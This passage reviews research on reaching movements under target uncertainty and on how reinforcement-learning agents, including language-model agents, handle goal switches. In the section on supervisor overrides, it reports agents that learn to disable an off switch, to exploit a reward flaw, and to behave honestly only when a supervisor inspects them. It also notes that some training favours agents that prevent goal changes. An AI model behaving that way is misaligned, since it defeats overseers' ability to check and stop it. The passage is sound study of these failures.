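Averaging could explain this if the brain blends only similar movements. To test this, Haith and colleagues kept the jumps at 45° and put virtual barriers between the targets, leaving a one-centimetre channel to each. Participants who hit a barrier heard an unpleasant noise and lost the points for that trial. The eight people in this experiment changed direction gradually without the barriers and much more abruptly with them, although the targets were the same. If the brain blended the two plans automatically, adding barriers should not have stopped the blending so easily.

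The optimal-control model of Haith and colleagues treats the person as an agent that cannot yet see its goal clearly. Let $p$ be the person's probability that the first of two targets is the true one. The model follows the log-odds $r = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which drift randomly during the movement because the person expects to learn more but doesn't know which target the evidence will favour. The best movement minimizes the expected value of

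$$p_T\,J_1(x_T) + (1-p_T)\,J_2(x_T) + J_u,$$

where $p_T$ is the probability at the end of the movement and $x_T$ is the hand's final direction. $J_1$ and $J_2$ are 0 if the hand hits the target in question and 1 if it misses. $J_u$ is the effort of turning, which grows with the square of the turning speed.

A simpler case shows why the distance between the targets matters. Suppose two equally likely targets are $s$ degrees apart, and the true one becomes clear just after the hand leaves. Turning through an angle $\theta$ has a penalty of $k\theta^2$, and a miss has a penalty of 1. Aiming at the midpoint always requires a turn of $s/2$, so its penalty is $ks^2/4$. Picking one target and never correcting misses half the time, so its expected penalty is 1/2. The midpoint is therefore better when $ks^2 < 2$. If the two strategies are equal at 90°, the midpoint's penalty is 0.125 at 45°, a quarter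 of the penalty for guessing. At 135° it is 1.125, which is more than the penalty for a certain miss.

The full model behaves similarly. When the targets are close together, the best initial aim shifts gradually as one becomes more likely, but when they are far apart, it switches abruptly to the more likely one. The model also predicts that people will fully correct for large target jumps sooner than for small ones, but in the experiment full correction took about the same time for every jump size. Haith and colleagues could reproduce this result by penalizing a miss ten times as heavily when the true target was the original one, a change they acknowledge making afterwards. They also chose the model's other settings by hand, so the model shows that optimization can produce the observed pattern but doesn't predict its exact timing.

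Alhussein and Smith (2021), in *Motor planning under uncertainty*, raise a more basic objection, that the target had already reached its final position before the hand moved. They think the direct movements after 135° jumps suggest that people also knew where it was. If so, the intermediate movements after 45° jumps were partial corrections to an old plan, and reveal little about planning for an uncertain target. Haith and colleagues assume instead that people need time to register even an obvious jump, so someone who moves soon after it is still unsure. Their assumption is also consistent with an abrupt switch between targets, because in the model people commit to the likelier of two distant targets even when they are unsure. Nobody measured what people believed as they started to move, so the jumping-target experiments can't show which explanation is right. The go-before-you-know task avoids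 this problem by revealing the target only after the hand has started moving.

### Slow reaches and fast ones

Wong and Haith (2017), in *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, varied how much people could gain by aiming between two possible targets. Sixteen people reached toward targets 20 centimetres away and 15° to 60° apart, and were shown the true one once their hand had moved 4 centimetres. In some blocks they had to move slowly, taking about 0.61 seconds, and in others quickly, taking about 0.33 seconds. A slow reach leaves time to turn toward the true target, so optimization predicts more in-between movements in slow reaches than in fast ones, while averaging predicts no effect of speed.

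In a second experiment, ten people saw the targets only when the starting signal sounded and had to move within 400 milliseconds. The table compares reaches with slower and faster hand speeds early in the movement, for both experiments.

| Hand speed (metres per second) | Success when aiming in between | Success when aiming at one target | Share of reaches aimed in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 0.20–0.30 | 74.5% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
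| First experiment, 0.40–0.50 | 34.9% | 44.7% | 15.7% |
| Second experiment, 0.28–0.30 | 55% | 27% | 57% |
| Second experiment, 0.36–0.38 | 27% | 40% | 31% |

A direct reach is a guess between two targets, so a success rate just under one half is about what we would expect in the first experiment. Aiming between the targets did much better than that at low speeds and worse at high speeds, and people accordingly aimed in between more often at low speeds. Even among reaches made under the same speed instruction, the slower ones were more often aimed in between. However, the success rates come from reaches that people chose, pooled over all participants, so they don't show exactly what each person would have gained by choosing differently.

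People also matched the best policy only roughly. In the second experiment, they still aimed between the targets on 31% of the faster reaches, where reaching directly for one target succeeded more often. This may reflect a general preference for waiting. According to *Modulation of initial movement for double potential targets with specific time constraints* (2021), earlier studies found that people prefer to react to the true target rather than decide in advance, even when they have very little time.

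Alhussein and Smith accept that these results show the brain does not always average. But they suspect that the speed requirement led people to deliberately pick one target and aim at it. That would still be a sensible response to a deadline, and the one the theory recommends, but it would not show how the brain prepares the movement when people do aim between the targets.

### Preparing for the middle or for the sides

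The forces that people prepare before they know the target can show how they plan their movements. Nashed, Diamond and colleagues (2017), in *Grip force when reaching with target uncertainty provides evidence for motor optimization*, had nine people hold an object attached to a robotic device. The device pulled the object towards the midline with a force of 0.73 newtons for every centimetre it moved to the side. There was almost no pull when people moved straight ahead. On the way to a target 30° to the left or right, the pull reached about 1.8 newtons after 5 centimetres, and people tightened their grip in advance.

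When both side targets were possible, people set off straight ahead with a loose grip. Their grip was significantly looser than in reaches to a single side target, so it was not an average of the two tight grips used for those targets. It did not differ significantly from the grip in reaches to a single target straight ahead, but with only eight people in the analysis, this doesn't prove that the grips were the same. The analysis left out a ninth person, who tended to aim at one target.

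Nashed and colleagues also note that averaging could still explain the loose grip if people had planned two curved movements that both started straight ahead. They think this is unlikely because people moved in nearly straight lines when they had only one target. Alhussein and Smith add that grip depends more on how much a load varies than on its average, and that the study did not report this variability.

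In their own experiment, averaging and optimization made almost opposite predictions. A robot arm pushed each person's hand sideways, with more force the faster the hand moved. It pushed in one direction during reaches to a left or right target and in the opposite direction during reaches to a central one. Sixteen people practised until they could counter most of the force. When both side targets were possible and people set off towards the middle, averaging predicted that they would push back as they had learned to for the side targets, while optimization predicted that they would push back as they had for the central one.

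The forces before the true target appeared scored +0.77 (95% confidence interval ±0.21) on a scale from −1 for a perfect match with averaging to +1 for a perfect match with optimization. After Alhussein and Smith corrected for the spread in people's directions, the score was +1.0 (±0.4).

People might average paths rather than forces, so Alhussein and Smith also placed a small obstacle in front of one target. To reach a blocked left target, all 26 people went around the obstacle on its left. Averaging that path with a direct reach to the right target would bring the hand closer to the obstacle than going straight ahead. When either target was possible, people steered 2.7° away from the obstacle on average, compared with almost no deviation when there was no obstacle. With a longer obstacle that forces people around its inner side, averaging and optimization both predict a movement away from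 it. An earlier study used such an obstacle and took the results as evidence for averaging. When Alhussein and Smith repeated that design with eight people, the results could not separate the two accounts.

These are the strongest results against averaging, but they don't show how readily people aim between the targets, because Alhussein and Smith adjusted each participant's time limit to keep them doing so. Participants also saw the targets for a full second before the signal, and may have worked out some of their response consciously.

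### Do two plans compete?

In *Action planning and control under uncertainty emerge through a desirability-driven competition*, Enachescu, Schrater and colleagues (2021) propose an account related to averaging but more flexible. In their model, the brain keeps a plan for each target and weights it by the target's probability and the effort of reaching it. The plans inhibit each other until one is strong enough to start the movement. If another plan is still active at that point, the hand heads somewhere between the targets.

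Their participants aimed midway between two equally likely targets, and closer to the likelier one when the odds were 80 to 20. Optimization also predicts this. A more distinctive finding is that reaches aimed in between started later, whatever the odds, as expected if a close competition takes longer. But the direction of the reach accounted for only about 14% of the variation in starting times when the targets were equally likely, and Wong and Haith found almost no relationship between direction and starting time in their first experiment.

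A weighted competition could make people hover at roughly the right times, so it is harder to rule out than automatic averaging. But it still seems to predict the wrong forces in the robot-arm experiment, where both competing plans called for the same push. The evidence from brain recordings has also weakened. Alhussein and Smith recount that researchers recording from monkeys had found activity for both targets at once, but had pooled single neurons over many trials. Later recordings from 100 to 160 neurons at a time showed a plan for one target or the other on each trial. The pooled data may therefore have mixed trials with different plans, although other brain areas may still hold both.

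### Who aims in between, and for what reward

Three of Wong and Haith's sixteen participants never aimed between the targets, even at speeds where participants who did so succeeded far more often. Wong, Green and Isaacs (2022), in *Motor Plans under Uncertainty Reflect a Trade-Off between Maximizing Reward and Success*, studied such differences between people in three experiments with 69 participants. They made one target more likely to be correct and the other more valuable. In the first experiment, likelihood influenced direct reaches about twice as much as reward did, with weights of 0.66 and 0.34. For reaches aimed between the targets, the weights were 0.43 for likelihood and 0.57 for reward. If these reaches were just blends of direct ones, the weights should be similar for both.

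Their last experiment set how much reward people could give up by hovering. People could go straight for one of two near targets without knowing which was correct, or pass through a box in the middle that revealed which of two farther targets was correct. The near targets were worth between one and four times as much as the far ones. If both sides are equally likely and equally valuable, and the person never misses, going straight for a near target earns half its reward on average, while passing through the box earns the full reward of a far one. Hovering then earns more on average if the near targets are worth less than twice as much as the far ones.

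People who were more willing to gamble in a separate test with money chose the box more often. This is surprising, since the box removes the gamble over which side is correct. Wong and colleagues suggest that people who aim in between are accepting a lower chance of success in pursuit of larger rewards. That fits the first experiment, where people gave greater weight to reward, but it doesn't explain why a gambler would prefer to wait for information.

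A target's likelihood can also influence people's choices when it no longer matters. In *Deciding While Acting* (2023), participants learned halfway through a reach either which target to hit or that they could choose freely. Before moving, they had seen which target was more likely to be required and the reward for hitting each one if it was. Free choices earned no reward, yet they followed the earlier probabilities more than the earlier rewards. One possible reason is that the hand was already closer to the likelier target, so choosing it required less of a turn.

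## What trained agents learn about goal switches

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can learn about goal switches only from its training episodes, and what it learns depends on how the learning algorithm treats the step on which the goal changes. Two agents can learn different policies from the same episodes, with the same switches and rewards, if their algorithms treat that step differently.

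### Three updates at a redraw

Most reinforcement learners don't wait until the end of an episode to judge an action. The agent keeps an estimate $Q_g(s,a)$ of the total reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ under goal $g$. After each step it sees a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and calculates a target:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_g(s',a').$$

The agent then moves its estimate part of the way towards the target. Suppose the estimate is 0.50, the step brings no reward, the best estimate for the next state is 0.90, and $\gamma = 0.95$. The target is $0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855$, and moving a tenth of the way towards it raises the estimate to about 0.536. The estimate for the next state may be wrong too, but it improves as the agent gains experience there, and the improvement spreads back to earlier states.

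Now suppose the environment replaces $g$ with $g'$ at the end of the step. The reward $r$ was for $g$, but the agent will choose its next action for $g'$. The algorithm can use one of three values for $s'$.

The *old-goal update* uses the target $r + \gamma V_g(s')$ whether or not the goal $g$ has been redrawn. The value estimates therefore don't depend on the hazard, and the agent learns the switch-blind policy.

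The *stopping update* treats the redraw as the end of the episode and uses $r$ alone as the target. A fraction $h$ of the targets then contain no later reward, so the average target is $r + \gamma(1-h)V_g(s')$, the same as for a permanent goal at the effective discount. The agent learns to hurry, but it ignores which state it will be in when the goal changes.

The *new-goal update* uses $r + \gamma V_{g'}(s')$. Averaged over all the redraws, the target becomes

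$$r + \gamma\big((1-h)V_g(s') + hW(s')\big),$$

which is the value equation. The agent learns both to hurry and to stay in good positions.

We can illustrate all three results by adding a third route to the earlier choice between a short one-way route and a long reversible one. Suppose the new route takes 8 steps, can't be left once the robot has started, and ends at a better cup, worth 1.5 instead of 1. The next-goal value along this route is 0.2, the hazard is 0.1, and the rest is as before. The table gives the value a robot would learn for each route.

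| Route | Old-goal update | Stopping update | New-goal update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps, one-way, better cup | 0.995 | 0.428 | 0.522 |
| 2 steps, one-way | 0.903 | 0.731 | 0.766 |
| 4 steps, reversible | 0.815 | 0.534 | 0.778 |

The robot sets off for the better cup with the old-goal update, takes the quickest route with the stopping update, and takes the reversible route with the new-goal update. The last column also gives each route's true value when goals can change. The robot that goes for the better cup expects 0.995 but receives 0.522 on average, about a third less than it could have received.

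If the world resets at every redraw, the stopping update leads to the right policy as long as the same future follows a completed goal as follows a redraw. But it can mislead an agent that can influence the hazard. Suppose every step carries an energy penalty. The stopping update leaves out all penalties after a redraw, so the agent learns to cause redraws, even though it will have just as much work to do afterwards.

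### Which training methods use which update

Q-learning's target contains the maximum value over next actions. If the agent observes its current goal along with everything else, the next observation contains $g'$, so Q-learning uses the value of $g'$ and makes the new-goal update without any special provision for switches. A program makes the old-goal update when it stores the goal separately and uses the same goal for both terms of the target.

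Hindsight goal relabelling deliberately changes the goal in recorded episodes so that an agent can learn much more from failed attempts. If a robot sets out for the kitchen but ends up in the bedroom, its steps still show how to reach the bedroom. The algorithm replaces the kitchen with the bedroom in the recorded steps, recalculates the rewards and learns from them as if the bedroom had been the goal all along. But if the relabelled goal stays the same throughout an episode, the agent learns the values of permanent goals, even if the original episode contained a switch.

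A designer could put the switches back in. The robot's movement from one tile to the next doesn't depend on its goal, so one recorded step can serve for any goal before the redraw and any goal after it. For a relabelled goal $g$, the target would be

$$r_g(s,a) + \gamma\Big((1-h)\max_{a'}Q_g(s',a') + h\sum_{g'}D(g')\max_{a'}Q_{g'}(s',a')\Big).$$

To do this, the designer must know $h$ and $D$ or estimate them from the switches in the recorded episodes. The sum can also reduce noise, because each step contributes the average over possible new goals instead of the single goal the environment drew.

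SARSA replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the agent actually takes next. If the goal is part of the observation, SARSA also makes the new-goal update. If it keeps using the old goal's estimates when the goal is redrawn, it updates toward $Q_g(s',a')$, which is the value of taking $a'$ and then returning to $g$. But the agent already chose $a'$ to serve $g'$, so it learns as if a switch diverts it from $g$ for only one step, when the new goal will probably last for many.

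Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly, making an action more likely if a high total reward followed it. What the agent learns about goal switches depends on which rewards that total includes. If it includes everything the agent earns after the action, whatever the goal at the time, training favors both finishing the current goal quickly and being well placed for the next one. If the total stops at the switch, training favors only finishing quickly.

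A designer might instead score the whole episode by the goal that was active when the agent acted. That score includes what happened after the switch, when the agent was no longer serving that goal, so this training doesn't produce a switch-blind agent. It favours an agent that judges the future by its present goal and therefore gains by preventing a switch. Many policy-gradient methods also use an estimate of the next state's value, and the designer must then make the same choice of update as in Q-learning.

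### What happens when someone overrides the agent

Small differences between algorithms can greatly change what an agent learns about interference. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied environments that sometimes carry out a different action than the agent's policy chose, as when a supervisor stops a robot. Their agents always keep the same goal, so the comparison with goal switches is only an analogy. The two cases are similar in that a goal switch also leads to later actions that the old goal would not have recommended.

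They distinguished two versions of SARSA. *Virtual Sarsa* learns from the next action the agent's own policy would choose, while *Empirical Sarsa* learns from the action the environment actually carries out. They also tested Q-learning and an evolution strategy, which tries many variations of a policy and keeps those that earn the most reward.

In one of their tasks, the agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality. It gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time, which ensures that it tries both. In either place it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while the exploit earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent is about to work in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would use the exploit there, the supervisor forces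 the agent to abort, which earns $-3$.

Langlois and Everitt also used two grid worlds from earlier research. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random.

| Algorithm | Chosen workplace | Action in simulation | Action in reality | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
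|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Honest | Exploit | Yes | No |

Given the payoffs, the policy that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned earns $-2.6$ per episode on average, because the supervisor keeps catching the agent. Empirical Sarsa's policy avoids the supervisor and earns 0.6. The evolution strategy found the highest-earning policy, which behaves honestly in the simulation but exploits the flaw when the agent is in reality, for an average of 2.7. An agent that was honest in both places would earn 1.8. Each algorithm's result was the same in all 100 training runs.

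Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody modified the agent's actions, provided they keep trying every action in every state. Earlier researchers had suspected that whether an algorithm ignores interference depends on whether it learns about its own policy or the best possible one. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it learns about its own policy and still ignores interference.

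Q-learning can learn to take goal switches into account, but only if its records include them. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if it recorded the action it had chosen instead of the random one that the environment carried out. The whisky's effects would then count as part of how the world responds to the agent's choices. Similarly, if the goal is part of the state, a redraw of the goal is an ordinary change of state, and Q-learning takes it into account.

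### Walking robots whose commands change

Designers of walking robots routinely change the goal during training. The goal is usually a velocity command, which specifies how fast the robot should move forwards and sideways and how fast it should turn. The robot receives a reward at every time step for matching the command.

The training library documented in mujocolab's *Commands* waits a random time before each new command, drawn from a range that the designer sets (3 to 8 seconds in the documentation's example). In a 20-second episode, the default length in LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*, this would produce about three new commands. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.isaacsim_envs.a1_walking* instead gives the robot a new command with a probability of 1/500 at each step after the first 50 steps of an episode. In Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.commands.commands_cfg*,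 setting the interval to infinity turns the changes off.

MushroomRL's hazard is constant after the first 50 steps. The other system has a waiting time between 3 and 8 seconds, so its hazard is zero for the first 3 seconds and $1/(8-t)$ per second at $t$ seconds after that. It rises from 0.2 per second at 3 seconds to 0.5 at 6 seconds and 1 at 7 seconds. The best policy in that system would therefore prepare more as a command gets older. But a robot that observes only its present command and its own movements can't tell how old the command is unless it has a memory or a clock.

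The policy sees the current command as part of its observation, so if the command changes before the next observation, a learner that values the next observation makes the new-goal update. The robot could then learn to prepare for a change, for instance by moving in a way that lets it change direction easily, but it has little reason to. At a hazard of 1/500, the odds of a redraw after any one step are 1 to 499. By the condition derived earlier for single moves, the robot should give up value under its current command only if the average gain under the next command is at least 499 times as large.

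The changes are still useful because they give the robot practice in responding to a new command. If each episode had only one command, the robot would usually start from the same standing position. When the command changes partway through, the robot may have to turn left while it is already running to the right. This training can therefore produce a robot that adapts well after a switch but, before the switch, acts almost exactly as a switch-blind robot would.

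LeggedGym-Ex faces a related problem at the end of an episode. If the learning algorithm treated the time limit like a fall, the robot would learn that nothing after 20 seconds matters. By default, LeggedGym-Ex signals when time has run out, so the algorithm can add the estimated value of the last state instead of stopping the sum of rewards there.

### When the agent has to notice the switch itself

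Liang and colleagues' agents must infer their goal from the rewards they receive, whereas a walking robot can read its command. In their smallest task, an agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid with two marked cells, only one of which gives a reward. The agent gains 1 for each step on the rewarded cell and loses 0.1 for each step anywhere else. At a hidden switch, the reward has an 80% chance of moving to the other marked cell and otherwise stays put. Each episode lasts 60 steps.

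Liang and colleagues give two different switch probabilities, 0.25 per step in their task description and 0.07 in their table of settings. They expect about four sessions per episode, where a session is the time between two switches. Only 0.07 fits this, since 0.25 would give about 15 switches in 60 steps.

Their method, DynaMITE-RL, trains a neural network to read the agent's history and produce a belief about which cell pays and whether a session has just ended. It modifies an older method, VariBAD, that assumes the goal stays the same for the whole episode. There are three changes:

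- After a switch, the network starts from a prediction of what usually follows the previous context, instead of starting from nothing.
- During a session, training penalizes the network if a new observation moves its belief further from the one it will hold at the end of that session. The goal stays the same within a session, so more observations should make the belief more accurate.
- VariBAD learns by reconstructing the whole episode from its belief. DynaMITE-RL reconstructs only the current session, because steps from other sessions may reflect a different goal.

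DynaMITE-RL earned an average of 42.9 per episode in the grid, and five other methods earned between 31.8 and 38.5. Given the size of the rewards, these averages correspond to about 44 of the 60 steps on the rewarded cell for DynaMITE-RL and between 34 and 40 for the other methods. An agent that stood on one marked cell for the whole episode would average 27, so VariBAD, at 31.8, did only slightly better than an agent that never responded to a switch. SecBAD, the best of the other methods at 38.5, allows for switches but assumes that each new context is independent of the last.

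The advantage was larger in some of the harder tasks. In one, a simulated robot arm scratches an itch that moves along a person's arm, but the robot cannot see where the itch is. DynaMITE-RL scored 231.2 and the best alternative scored 114.6.

Liang and colleagues also trained agents on recorded data, with and without parts of the method. In the grid, the full method scored 41.8. It scored 38.2 without the penalty on the belief and 33.4 without the model of how one context follows another. An agent trained with information about the goal scored 44.6. Most of the benefit came from learning how goals change, and an agent that had learned this without seeing its goal scored less than 3 points below the agent that had information about the goal.

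These scores measure how well an agent notices a switch and recovers from it. The agent also returns to a starting position at each switch, in both the published pseudocode and the formal model, so it would gain nothing by waiting between the two cells. In another task, where a simulated two-legged runner had to match a hidden target speed, Liang and colleagues varied the hazard, the probability of a switch at each step, from 0 to 1. VariBAD's scores fell steeply as switches became more common, and DynaMITE-RL's fell less. When the context changed at every step, the two did about equally well. The reported results are total scores, which can't show whether the agents ran differently before a switch.

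### A new goal partway through an XLand game

An agent can adapt to a new goal even if its goal never switched during an episode in training. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents trained in XLand, a simulated 3D world that generates a huge variety of games. A typical goal is to put the yellow sphere near the purple pyramid. The agents can read their goal at every step, but in training it stayed the same throughout each episode.

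The researchers took 500 simple test tasks and lengthened the episodes by half. The agent had one goal for the first third of each longer episode, then received another and had the length of a normal episode to pursue it. To simulate a fresh start, the researchers erased another agent's memory when the goal changed. The two agents' scores on the new goal were nearly identical.

The test was easy because each goal involved a single relation between objects, the other players did nothing, and the agent could read the new goal immediately. The fresh start reset only the agent's memory, and both versions continued from wherever pursuing the first goal had left them. The comparison therefore shows that remembering the old goal did no harm, but it doesn't show whether the agent was in a good position when the goal changed.

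The agents were trained with a hazard of zero, so nothing in their training favored anything but a switch-blind policy. Such a policy is good enough for adapting, because an agent that has learned what to do under every goal can start acting on the new one. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues' robot-arm policies almost always failed when a new instruction named another object. One likely reason for the difference is that XLand's training covered so many combinations of worlds and goals that the agent had to take the goal into account to succeed.

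Another test in XLand shows what such training can leave out. The researchers placed an object on the far side of an inescapable chasm. The agent needed to build a ramp across, but it fell in and got stuck. The training worlds had no inescapable areas, and the researchers suggest that this is why the agents act as if they can't get trapped. Avoiding one-way moves is a large part of preparing for a new goal, and an agent can't learn to do this in worlds where it can always walk back, even if its goal switches during training.

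### Language models that receive an update mid-task

XLand's agents are now an older example, and much of the recent work on changing goals concerns language models that carry out tasks on websites. *When Users Change Their Mind* introduces InterruptBench, a benchmark for this setting based on 165 tasks in areas such as online shopping, maps and software projects.

The researchers used a language model to rewrite each task as an initial request followed by one or more updates. An update can add a missing detail, correct a mistake or withdraw an unnecessary condition. The initial request and the updates always add up to the original task. To test an agent, the researchers let it work on the initial request alone and recorded its actions. They then replayed 60% of those actions, inserted the update and let the agent continue.

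The tests covered six models from 2025: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Large 3 and a version of Qwen3. When the update added a detail, Opus completed about 50% of the tasks within 10 actions after the update and 55% within 30. Sonnet completed 40% and 44%, and Haiku 33% and 38%. The other three models completed between 23% and 30% within 30 actions. Newer models may well do better.

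Almost all of the improvement came in the first 10 actions, so lack of time wasn't the main reason agents failed. When a model failed both with and without the update, it usually wrote more text after receiving the update. Haiku wrote about 2,600 more tokens (word fragments). When a model succeeded in both cases, the update barely changed the length of its work, which suggests it could build on what it had already done.

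In one of the map tasks, an agent is comparing walking and driving times to a university. It has already entered a starting point and requested a route when the user says that the trip should begin at Randyland, an art museum. The difficulty is that the agent must now undo work it did on the page for the old request. In the failed attempt, it acknowledges the message but leaves the old starting point in the form, so it reports times for the wrong trip. In the successful attempt, it changes the starting point and recalculates the route before answering.

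The researchers also varied when the update arrived. Opus completed 47% of the tasks when the update came after 20% of the original actions and 57% when it came after 80%, while Sonnet's completion rate fell from 47% to 42%. The researchers conclude that large models do better with later updates and smaller models with earlier ones. This conclusion is shaky because the results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical in every category at three of the four update times, and those for Qwen and Mistral are identical at one. These matches suggest a copying error.

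Most models scored higher on InterruptBench when they received more updates. With a mixture of additions, corrections and withdrawals, Opus completed 5% of the tasks without any updates, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. The initial request is incomplete or incorrect, and each update supplies information the agent needs, so these results don't show that frequent changes of mind are helpful. InterruptBench tests whether an agent can use new information about a fixed intention. In a goal-switching problem, the old request was correct until the switch, and the new one may be unrelated to it.

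Reinforcement learning might make language models better at handling goal changes, but only under certain conditions. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies a related conflict, in which an agent's familiar action may have stopped working. Before reinforcement learning, the models changed actions after a failure about as often as an ideal statistical reasoner would. Training that rewarded successful outcomes then moved them towards the best policy, so they switched more often when it helped and less often when it did not. But when the researchers made switching rare in the models' initial training text, reinforcement learning made it even rarer instead of teaching the models to switch.

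This problem could also keep an agent from learning to prepare for a goal switch. Even with the new-goal update, the robot learns the value of the reversible route only if it sometimes takes that route. Similarly, a language model that never saves a draft before placing an order can't earn a reward for doing so, no matter how often its users change their minds.

### Measuring what an agent does before a switch

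*Adaptation* is what an agent does after its goal changes, and *anticipation* is what it does beforehand because the goal might change. The XLand test and InterruptBench measure only adaptation. The XLand researchers discarded the behaviour before the switch. InterruptBench replays the earlier behaviour from a run in which no update came, so the benchmark can't show whether the agent would have acted differently if it had expected to hear from its user again.

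A high score after a switch also doesn't show that an agent prepared for it. The agent may have recovered quickly from a bad position, or the task may have put it in a good one by chance. The robotics experiments on anticipatory planning come closer to showing preparation, but their robots always finish the current task before starting the next.

An experimenter could measure anticipation directly by training several groups of agents on the same tasks, each group with a different hazard, and recording what they do before any switch. In a small grid world, the experimenter can solve the value equation exactly and calculate $W$ for every state. The groups could then be compared on the average $W$ of the states they visit, how often they make irreversible moves, how long they wait before committing to one goal, and how often they choose a smaller, sooner reward.

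The final tests should include episodes in which the agent expects a switch but none happens. Otherwise the groups would be hard to compare, because at a hazard of 0.2 only about 11% of episodes with ten possible redraws have none. The tests shouldn't include too many of these episodes in a row, though, because an agent with a memory could infer that the hazard had fallen and would then be right to stop preparing.

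Changing one feature at a time would also help identify what the agents had learned. The table shows how agents trained with each of the three updates would be expected to behave before a switch, assuming they can both save time and improve their position by giving something up.

| Change in training | Old-goal update | Stopping update | New-goal update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher hazard, world resets at a switch | No change | More hurrying | More hurrying |
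| Higher hazard, agent keeps its position | No change | More hurrying | More hurrying, more detours through good positions, or both |
| One later goal becomes more likely, same hazard | No change | No change | Stays closer to that goal |

The last row is the clearest test of positioning. The hazard is the same before and after the change, so a general tendency to rush can't explain a difference in where the agents go.

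The hazards should also be far enough from the point where the best policy changes. If the agent can choose only between the short one-way route and the long reversible one, the long route is better by 0.01 at a hazard of 0.1. An agent could easily miss such a small difference, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had learned nothing about switches. Hazards of 0.02 and 0.2 would make a fairer test, because the short route is better by about 0.07 at 0.02 and the long route is better by about 0.11 at 0.2.

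With language models, an experimenter could state the chance of a goal switch in the instructions instead of teaching it through training. The experimenter might tell one group of agents that the user never changes an order, and another that the user changes one order in three before the end of the day. If the second group more often saves a draft, chooses a refundable option or leaves the purchase until last, the agents may be anticipating a switch, or they may just be more careful because the instructions mention a possible problem. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter would also need a version in which drafts and refunds are useless for the new request.
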